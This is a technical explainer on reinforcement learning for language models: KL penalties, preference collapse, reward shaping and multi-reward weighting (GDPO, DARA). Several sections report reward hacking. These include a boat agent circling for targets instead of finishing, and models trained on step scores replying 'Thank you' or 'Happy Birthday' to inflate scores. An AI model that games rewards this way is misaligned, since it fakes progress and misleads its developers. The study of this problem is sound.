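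When two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gives. By the formula above, an answer a hundred times rarer than another needs an extra 0.46 of reward at β = 0.1 to become equally common. In their experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the adjustment increased variety without lowering quality.

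This result appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart. However, their formula describes training on expected reward alone, and the KL penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back. They state that the drift occurs regardless of such penalties, but this is true only of the part of the update that comes from the reward.

A larger β preserves more of the starting model but lowers performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports training models on mathematics with β = 0.04, a much larger penalty than in its other runs. Training took longer to collapse, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in theory. Variety keeps declining without the penalty. Adding the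 penalty lets a capable starting model keep useful alternatives, but it may stop a weak one from improving enough.

A very small β may also lead the network to repeat one correct answer. When rewards are 0 or 1, the ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, but it can easily learn to repeat a single answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the gain in correctness outweighs any loss of resemblance to the starting model, so training drifts toward repetition, though the argument doesn't predict how far.

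### Preference collapse and a proposed remedy

The loss of variety became a question of fairness when developers trained models on human opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that the share of people who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. The rewards then differ by only 0.04, but a model that maximizes reward without a penalty still gives the majority's answer every time. A KL penalty with β = 1 would reproduce the 51-to-49 split if the starting model gave both answers equally often, but starting models rarely do. In tests on pairs of answers from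 two models, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model was much less one-sided. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when the trained model practically ignores the minority.

A proposed matching regularizer replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer y, which shrinks as the answer becomes more common. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and this reproduces people's shares of preference. Matching in Herrnstein's sense would instead make the probability proportional to r itself.

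The bonus caused trouble in practice because nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless, and a meaningless string is rare enough to earn a large bonus. The smaller of two test models, OPT-1.3B, began to write unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to answers that the starting model already found reasonably likely and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This version reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. The gap remained large, and the test compared the models with a reward model rather than directly with people.

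Later work turned from this regularizer to the objective and the rewards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) showed how strongly an ordinary β exaggerates a majority. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by its share of preference, with that share raised to the power 1/β. If two answers start out equally likely and 70 percent of people prefer one of them, β = 0.1 makes that answer about 4,800 times as likely as the other. The remedies by GX-Chen and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues came later. Both change the reward instead of adding a bonus for every unlikely string of text.

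### Why early frequency still matters

All these optima describe where training would end if it ran long enough. Learning a behavior that the policy rarely tries can take a very long time, because the update contains the factor p(1 − p). In the two-option program, with fixed rewards and no penalty, a better option that starts at 1 percent needs about eight times as many updates to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent. One that starts at 0.1 percent needs about 76 times as many as the one that starts at 10 percent. If training stops before then, the policy has hardly learned the better option.

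GRPO reduces this handicap by dividing by the standard deviation. With a yes-or-no reward and groups of sixteen, the average push at 1 percent is about 13 times weaker than at 50 percent, instead of 25 times.

Slow learning does more damage when behaviors share parts of a network. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed this in *Ray Interference* with a program that faces two situations, each with a different correct action. The program has one adjustable number for each situation and a third that both situations share. Raising the shared number makes one action more likely in both situations and the other less likely.

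For a language model, the situations could be harmless requests, where it should comply, and dangerous ones, where it should refuse. The shared number is then a general readiness to comply. Let J₁ be the probability of complying with a harmless request and J₂ the probability of refusing a dangerous one, and write u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). If both kinds of request are equally common, refusals change at the rate

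u₂(2u₂ − u₁).

Refusals therefore become less common whenever u₁ is more than twice u₂, even though every refusal earns a reward. This happens, for example, if the model complies with half of the harmless requests and refuses a tenth of the dangerous ones. The updates for complying raise the shared number faster than the few rewarded refusals lower it.

Unequal shares of the data have a similar effect. If harmless requests make up a share f₁ of the prompts and dangerous ones a share f₂, refusals decline whenever f₁u₁ is more than twice f₂u₂. If a model complies with 90 percent of requests of both kinds, u₁ and u₂ are equal. Refusals then rise from the start if the shares are equal, but fall at first if harmless requests are more than twice as common as dangerous ones.

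The decline is temporary in this small model, because the only stable end point is one where both behaviors are fully learned. But once the model complies with nearly every harmless request, refusals may have become so rare that learning them takes very long, while total reward stays almost flat. Schaul and colleagues measured how often this happens when programs start with low performance. In a fifth of the runs, progress at its slowest fell to a hundred-thousandth or less on their scale. These plateaus were more likely when the program's starting performance in the two situations was more unequal. With more situations, later plateaus lasted exponentially longer.

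The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, and also when the program learned from examples of the correct action. With this supervised learning, the speed factor is 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), so it is largest for behaviors the program almost never shows. Language models usually learn from examples before reinforcement learning begins, which moves many behaviors out of the slow region, but behaviors that the examples hardly cover still start there.

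## A racing boat that never finished: rewards for intermediate steps

A policy can take a very long time to learn a rare behavior from that behavior's reward alone, so developers often reward intermediate steps too. The policy may then learn to collect these smaller, more frequent rewards without ever completing the behavior.

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI published an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they used the game to measure how well learning programs raced.

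The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

### How small rewards outweigh a large one

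Giving points for finishing would not necessarily have solved the problem, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, a reward that arrives T steps from now counts for γ^T times its size. A reward of r that arrives every k steps without end is worth

r · γ^k / (1 − γ^k).

Suppose finishing takes 500 steps, earns 1,000 points and ends the race, while circling earns 1 point every ten steps with no time limit.

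| Discount factor per step | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 606 | 99 |
| 0.9999 | 951 | 999 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent does better by circling, even though the prize is worth a thousand times as much as a target, because the prize is too far away to count for much. At 0.9999, circling is still better because the laps never end and many of them count almost fully. A limit of 500 steps would solve the problem at 0.9999, since circling could then earn at most 50 points, but it would make almost no difference at 0.99.

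### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered a similar problem eighteen years before the boat. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

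Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the bonus

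F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The main idea of the proof is to add up the discounted bonuses along an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, stays the same. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

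A loop of three states shows how potential-based shaping differs from an ordinary bonus. The numbers follow an example in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). A bicycle can ride from A to B to C, and from C it can go on to the goal or return to A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. The ordinary bonus adds 3 for each step toward C. The potentials are 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal, and there is no discounting.

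| Step | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap, after step costs | +3 | −3 |

With ordinary bonuses, riding straight to the goal earns 104 and each extra lap adds 3, so the bicycle does best by circling forever. Potential-based bonuses give the same totals as no bonuses, so riding straight to the goal earns 98 and each lap loses 3. The bonuses around a lap still cancel when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.9 they are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum from A is 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0.

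Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in others. Giving each bonus only once, for example, stops the agent from collecting it on every lap, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus can still change which route is best. A bonus given at every step may also encourage an agent to put off finishing.

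The potential of the final state also matters. If the episode could also end at C, with its potential still at 6, the bicycle could stop there and keep the 6 points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to set the potential to zero at every end state.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Potential-based bonuses would have subtracted as much reward when the boat turned back as they added when it went forward. But they only preserve the best policy for the existing reward, so the developers would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

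### When training stops early

The theorem compares policies by their returns and doesn't determine which policy a training run will have reached when it stops. A good potential can shorten the search for a good policy. The ideal potential for each state is the return the best policy would earn from there, because the bonuses then show how much each move gains or loses. Ng and colleagues tested one problem on a grid where each move succeeded 80 percent of the time. They set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total penalty for the remaining steps.

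In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's estimates of progress as the potential. They compared all the fixed policies in a three-state problem, and the same policy was best under every potential they tried, including one with values up to 20 times the ordinary reward. However, they warn that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering the agent away from useful states. They left the bonuses out of their training runs because querying the language model at every step would have taken weeks, so they didn't measure how much such bonuses help or hurt in practice.

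Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies programs that estimate the value of each action. Such a program makes the same updates with the bonuses as it would without them if its starting estimates included the potential. The bonuses therefore act like starting estimates, which may be wrong. If training ends before the program has corrected them, its behavior may still reflect the potential more than the goal. The proof covers programs that store a separate value for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same holds for neural networks.

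Potential-based bonuses may have even less effect in the policy-gradient methods used on language models. If REINFORCE credits each step with the undiscounted sum of the rewards that follow it, the bonuses after a step taken in state s add up to −Φ(s) whatever the model does there. They therefore change the noise in the update but not its expected direction. If GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, the bonuses contribute the same −Φ(s₀) to every answer in a group and cancel out, so a model that never succeeds would learn nothing from them.

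Some methods therefore credit each step with its own change in potential. *TRACE* (2026) trains search agents this way. It estimates how promising the attempt is before and after each tool call and credits the call with the difference, while keeping the usual reward for the final answer. *TACO* (2026) also scores steps by a difference in potential, but acknowledges that the theorem no longer strictly applies, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and the potential only approximates a state's true value.

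### Scoring the steps of a written answer

Many language model developers have used a simpler kind of step reward, in which a second network, called a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning in an answer. These scores are usually not differences in potential, so if training adds them up, a model can earn more reward by writing more steps that score well, just as the boat earned more by hitting more targets.

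In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 8,000 math problems. They trained a process reward model on human judgments of individual solution steps and used it to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When each solution step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. A version that also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

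One answer from the training run shows how summing went wrong. Three of its nine steps planned the solution and scored between 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carried it out, and most of these contained errors and scored below zero. Summing gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. It gave all six solution steps negative credits, even the two that had scored 0.90 and 0.70, because later errors outweighed those scores. Updates like this teach the model to plan and then stop.

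Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the lowest score, so adding good steps no longer raises an answer's total. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. In a milder version of the calculation for the nine-step answer, every step got negative credit, and the first incorrect step got the lowest.

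| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Step scores, lowest one counts | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus final answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

Combining step scores with final answers also did best on two other models. Its lead in the table is less secure than it looks because nearly all of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5.

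Using the lowest score delayed exploitation but did not end it. At about training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to earn higher scores while getting fewer answers right. It had learned to reply with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads an answer from left to right, and it gave these harmless openings high scores without accounting for the missing solution. In another version, the algorithm calculated the average in a way that wrongly penalized answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step.

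Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar behavior with two publicly available process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on difficult competition problems using step scores alone. Its reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4 percent of its answers were correct. A model this small would probably have solved few of these problems anyway, so the important result is that its reward rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers attribute 43 percent of the rise to changes in style. One process reward model counted the lowest step score, and the model trained with it wrote very little, since each further step could lower its reward but never raise it. The other counted the last step's score, and the model trained with it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning.

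Even accurate step scores can reward the wrong thing. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes giving +1 for every sentence that agreed with a source text and −1 for every one that did not. The model began writing sentences that were correct but added no information, and the developers had to add a penalty for them.

Some odd changes in the steps have causes other than exploitation. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained on step rewards came to write many answers with one marked step or none. The paper attributes this mainly to a limit on answer length, because the number of steps stayed much more varied in a run without the limit. That run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

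### What dense rewards gain

Despite these failures, developers keep returning to step rewards because rewarding only the final answer wastes a lot of information. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers from a training run. In 88 percent of them, at least one step was correct before the first error, and on average the steps before that error made up 34 percent of the total. Training on final answers alone discourages these correct steps along with the mistake.

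They also looked at 30 competition problems. On eight of them, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached a correct answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The many extra attempts weaken this result, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening.

In theory, rewarding intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for training. Liu and colleagues consider a problem that takes H steps and has very few correct paths. Training on final answers needs on the order of 2^H/H samples, because the model gets no reward unless the whole sequence is right. Rewarding correct openings reduces this to the order of H. For 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20. Their method uses the process reward model only to find the first error, and gives a single fixed reward for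 all the steps before it. This reward is no larger than the reward for a correct answer, and because it is fixed, adding steps to a wrong answer can't increase it.

Measured speedups are much smaller. With step scores, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent as many training steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that rewards for progress made learning 1.8 times as efficient in a robot-control task, but only about 1.1 times as efficient in training a language model with GRPO.

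Part of the benefit may come from crediting partial success rather than from identifying which step deserves the credit. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares rewards for agents that work over many turns, mostly with five training runs for each. The model scored 0.522 before training. A yes-or-no reward for the outcome lowered its average score to 0.484, while a graded reward spread evenly over the turns raised it to 0.563. Three grades (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96 percent of the graded reward's advantage, since even coarse grades can distinguish between attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. Concentrating the reward on particular turns reduced the score to 0.510, with little difference between rewarding the right turns and rewarding shuffled ones.

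*RSPO* (2026) keeps step rewards out of the final objective and uses them only to guide exploration toward solutions that outcome rewards alone might miss. It includes the attempts found this way when it updates the final policy, but scores them only by whether they completed the task, so an attempt that collects many step rewards without finishing receives no reward in that update.

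## Language models trained on several rewards: how often each reward gives a signal

A language model trained to use software tools can earn one reward for making the right tool call and another for laying out its answer so that other programs can read it. Both rewards are available on every prompt, but models learn the two behaviors at very different speeds. One reason may be that the rewards differ in how often they score one answer higher than another.

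Most experiments on this question use one of two tasks. In the tool-calling task, the model reads a request and a list of tools, reasons, and writes its tool calls. It earns a format reward of 1 if the required markers appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. It also earns a correctness reward between −3 and 3, which rises with the number of tool names, parameter names and parameter values that match a reference answer. In the mathematics task, the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

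### What summing first throws away

The usual approach is to add up each answer's rewards and apply GRPO to the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this erases differences between answers. For example, in a group of two answers where one earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether its total is 1 or 2, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

In larger groups, summing the rewards can also hide which reward an answer earned. Suppose a model writes four answers to a tool-calling prompt, and each is marked either correct or incorrect.

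| Answer | Format | Correct | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats A, B and C alike because each has a total of 1. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterward:

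Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − meanₖ) / standard deviationₖ.

Here k runs over the rewards. Two of the four answers have the right format, so the format reward contributes +1 to each of them. Only one answer is correct, so the correctness reward contributes +1.73 to it, and C has the highest sum. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch, which keeps updates from growing as a developer adds rewards. Without this rescaling, some runs failed to converge.

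GDPO gives no training signal for some groups of answers with tied total rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. GDPO calculates advantages for each reward separately, but with two yes-or-no rewards these are exact opposites and add up to zero.

Two Qwen2.5 models trained for 100 steps on about 4,000 tool-calling examples, with five runs per method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 17.9 percent accuracy on a public test and reached 30.2 percent with GRPO and 32.8 percent with GDPO. Its share of correctly formatted answers rose from 4.7 percent to 76.3 percent with GRPO and 80.7 percent with GDPO. GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correctly formatted answers.

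GDPO's clearest gain in mathematics was with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model solved 29.4 percent of the problems from AIME, a hard school competition, after training with GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. Fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO, and the GRPO run began to deteriorate after about 400 steps. But for two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison in *SAW* and found GDPO 1.3 points ahead of GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points behind on the larger one. GDPO is probably a modest improvement over GRPO, though not on every model or benchmark.

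Some developers skip the division by the standard deviation, which would also keep totals of 1 and 2 distinct. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make correct calls but never produced the required format in testing. They attribute the failure to unstable training. The scales of the rewards may also have contributed. Correctness spans six points and format only one, so without the division, a group whose responses differ only in format produces a much smaller update.

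### The easier reward still comes first

GDPO puts the rewards on the same scale, but the model still learns them at different speeds. In the mathematics runs, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods. Correctness fell during that time and recovered later.

A developer who cares more about correct answers than short ones would naturally give the length reward a smaller weight. The table shows the effect of lowering that weight for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO and tested on AIME. The last two rows come from runs in which only correct answers could earn the length reward.

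| Which answers can earn the length reward | Weight on length | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct ones only | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct ones only | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight made almost no difference, and even at a quarter of the weight, 96 percent of the answers stayed within the limit. A weight of 0.75 led to more violations than 0.5 did, so lowering the weight didn't reliably increase violations. Changing the condition for the reward had a much larger effect. Once short wrong answers earned no reward, the model kept more of its long solutions and became more accurate than before training, and lowering the weight then steadily increased violations.

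Under GRPO, the weight on the length reward makes no difference in groups where only length varies, such as when all sixteen answers to a hard problem are wrong. The weight still affects training in these groups under GDPO, but lowering it only slows the learning of an easy habit, which the model can probably still learn in 500 training steps.

How easy a reward is to earn depends on what the model can do before training. In tool-calling runs by He and colleagues, the model learned format after correctness, even though matching a layout sounds simpler than choosing the right tool. Correctness leveled off by about step 25 to 30, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped rising. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the required format only 0.23 percent of the time. At that rate, with four answers per prompt,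 about 99 percent of groups would have no well-formatted answer and so no format signal. Correctness earns partial credit, so even poor answers often differ in score. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness varied in 61 percent of groups during the first ten steps.

### From active groups to advantage energy

Zheng and colleagues calculated how much this difference matters under GDPO. They start from active-group density, the share of groups in which a reward differs between answers. In groups of eight answers, the density is 0.99 for a yes-or-no reward earned half the time and 0.08 for one earned 1 percent or 99 percent of the time.

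These figures assume the same success rate on every prompt, and real densities are lower when the rate varies between prompts. If a model always gets the format right on half the prompts and never on the other half, its average success rate is 50 percent but no group is active.

The next step is to measure how much signal each active group supplies. Zheng and colleagues square every answer's advantage and add up the squares, and they call the total the advantage energy. They calculate the standard deviation s with G − 1 in the denominator, where the examples above used G:

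s² = Σ (rᵢ − mean)² / (G − 1).

The energy of an active group is therefore

Σ Aᵢ² = Σ (rᵢ − mean)² / s² = G − 1.

With eight answers, every active group has an energy of 7, regardless of how the rewards are distributed. If one answer succeeds, it contributes about 6.1 and the seven failures together contribute the remaining 0.9. If four succeed, each of the eight answers contributes 0.875. A group whose rewards are all equal has an energy of zero.

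For a batch of B prompts and a reward with density π, the total energy is

E = B · π · (G − 1).

In a batch of 512 prompts with eight answers each, a reward that the model earns half the time is active in about 508 groups and has a total energy of about 3,560. A reward that it earns 1 percent of the time is active in about 40 groups and has a total energy of about 280. GDPO equalizes the active groups but leaves this 13-to-1 ratio between the rewards.

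The correction follows directly. Multiplying a reward's advantages by a weight w multiplies its energy by w². To match the reward with the highest density, π_max, the weight must satisfy w²π = π_max, so

w = √(π_max / π).

In the example, this gives the rarer signal a weight of 3.6. Zheng and colleagues call the method density-aware reward aggregation (DARA) and recalculate the weights for every batch. They cap the weight at 5, and the cap applies when a reward is active in fewer than 1/25 as many groups as the densest one. A reward that is active nowhere in the batch keeps a weight of 1 because it has no signal to amplify.

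DARA has two versions. The two-sided version applies the weight to all of a reward's advantages. This also enlarges penalties, so a correct answer that runs slightly over the length limit may lose more for its length than it gains for being correct. To avoid this, the positive-only version applies the weight only to advantages above zero.

### What the correction changed

On tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's format reward reached 0.8 by step 14 or 15 with the two versions of DARA, by step 19 with GDPO, and by step 34 with GRPO (medians over five runs).

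On mathematics, the methods differed only once the model had nearly mastered the length limit. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 80 percent of its training answers within the limit by step 20 under GDPO and both versions of DARA. It reached 99 percent at step 111 with GDPO, step 66 with positive-only DARA and step 59 with two-sided DARA. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding steps were 142, 56 and 50.

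This pattern fits the theory, because a nearly mastered reward is active in few groups. At step 40, the length reward had 31 to 46 percent of the energy of the correctness reward under GDPO's normalization. Two-sided DARA kept the two energies equal until the required weight reached the cap, at step 48, 59 or 62 depending on the model. After that, the length reward would have had less than 4 percent of the energy of the correctness reward without the correction, but it typically had 39 to 49 percent with the capped weight.

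In a further test, Zheng and colleagues added a third reward to the tool-calling task, for keeping the written reasoning to 16 words or fewer. Under GDPO, average format compliance fell from 97.1 to 94.4 percent, and on conversations with several turns it fell from 91.4 to 83.2 percent. Under two-sided DARA, the average barely changed, from 97.6 to 97.4 percent. They conclude that the new reward had crowded out the format signal and that DARA prevented this. GRPO's results fit this explanation less well, because its average format compliance rose from 81 to 88 percent when the third reward was added. The three-reward figures also come from only three runs per method.

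The faster learning had a price in accuracy, shown here after 50 steps as averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| | 7B: accuracy | 7B: over the limit | 4B: accuracy | 4B: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 56.2% | 68.2% | 33.6% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 9.7% | 62.1% | 8.1% |
| GDPO | 57.5% | 6.8% | 60.8% | 7.6% |
| DARA, positive-only | 58.3% | 3.7% | 60.3% | 4.4% |
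| DARA, two-sided | 56.0% | 1.1% | 58.8% | 1.7% |

Every method lowered the models' accuracy, and two-sided DARA, which enforced the limit most strictly, lowered it the most. Part of the loss is temporary. In the 500-step GDPO run by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an average accuracy of 68.8 percent, slightly above the 68.0 percent it started with. But after 100 steps on the 4-billion-parameter model, two-sided DARA was still less accurate than GRPO, at 60.5 percent compared with 63.0. By then only 0.7 percent of GRPO's answers exceeded the limit, so stricter enforcement had little left to improve.

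Zheng and colleagues tried giving the length reward a constant weight of 5 from the start of training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This produced fewer violations than positive-only DARA (3.1 percent against 4.2 percent) but lower accuracy (46.8 percent against 48.0 percent). Compared with the two-sided version, the violation rate was nearly the same and accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Early in training, the length reward already varies in many groups, so a large weight at that stage mostly reduces the influence of the correctness reward. The adaptive weight avoids some of the resulting loss in accuracy, but the gain is only about one point.

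### How far density explains the speed

The format reward's density peaked as the reward rose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that density limited the speed of learning. Any yes-or-no reward that goes from rarely earned to usually earned passes through the middle range, where density is highest, so the peak would appear either way.

Changing the group size is a better test. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of answers per step at 2,048 and divided them into groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32. Larger groups are more likely to contain both a success and a failure, so the theory predicts faster learning even though each step covers fewer prompts. Format density rose with group size under every method, and the format reward reached 0.8 sooner. With GDPO, the model learned format slowly and inconsistently in small groups but reliably in groups of 16 and 32. But larger groups also give a more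 accurate average to compare each answer with, so density may not account for the whole improvement.

The word "energy" can also mislead, because two rewards with equal energy don't push the policy equally hard. Each active group pushes the policy toward earning the reward and also adds some random error. Over many groups the pushes add up in proportion to the number of groups, while the errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. For a reward with density π and weight w, roughly,

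average push ∝ w · π, and random error ∝ w · √π.

The square-root weight makes the random errors equal, as Zheng and colleagues show in an appendix, but not the average pushes. In the example with densities of 0.99 and 0.08, the scarcer reward has about 8 percent of the other's average push without the correction and about 28 percent with it. Equal pushes would need a weight of about 13, and the scarcer reward would then add 3.6 times as much random error as the common one. Only more active groups can improve the ratio of push to error within a single reward, because the weight multiplies both.

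Format learning seems to be slowed by badly placed credit as well as by scarce signals. Zhai and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Zheng's, kept the weights unchanged and changed which tokens receive credit. GDPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although a format check depends on only a few markers. Their method runs the answer through the model again, with and without the checker's information in the prompt, and finds the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. It then distributes half of each reward's advantage according to the size of these changes. The format reward reached 0.8 at step 13, slightly sooner than with DARA. After ten steps the model produced the right format in 97 percent of test cases, compared with 2 percent for GDPO. Correcting either problem gives a similar gain in speed.

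The methods differ much less at the end of training. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, two-sided DARA finished 1.4 points above GDPO on one set of tool-calling tests and 1.0 point above on another. Zhai and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.7 points between GDPO runs on the same tests, so these gains could be due to chance. On the 3-billion-parameter model, positive-only DARA and GDPO tied. The experiments support a difference in training speed, which matters most when a run stops early or a reward stays scarce throughout.

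The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the rewards that DARA accelerated were for format and length. Both rewards were available on every prompt. None of the runs tested a reward that has low density because it applies to few prompts, such as a safety reward that applies to one prompt in a thousand. The mathematics runs also discarded every group in which all the answers had the same total reward. This removed groups where each answer was either correct but too long or short but wrong, which is where the two objectives conflict most directly.

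### Almost never earned and almost always earned

DARA gives the same extra weight to a reward the model almost never earns as to one it almost always earns. A developer may not want this, because the model has yet to learn the task behind the first reward but can already do the task behind the second, where its remaining failures may or may not matter.

He and colleagues weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward earned with probability p, this equals √((1 − p)/p), which is large when the model rarely earns the reward and small when it almost always does. The table compares the two rules, using groups of eight, for a reward trained alongside another that the model earns half the time.

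| How often the model earns the reward | Active-group density | Weight under DARA | Weight under SAW, relative to the other reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

For a nearly mastered reward, the two weights differ by a factor of about 36. Like SAW, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

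The disagreement is about whether the remaining differences between answers are real. He et al. regard them as noise. In their example, a nearly mastered reward varies by only 0.05 between answers, but normalization turns this into advantages of ±1.41, almost as large as the +1.73 given to a lone success on the other reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum random error in a normalized update rises as the rewards in a group become more alike.

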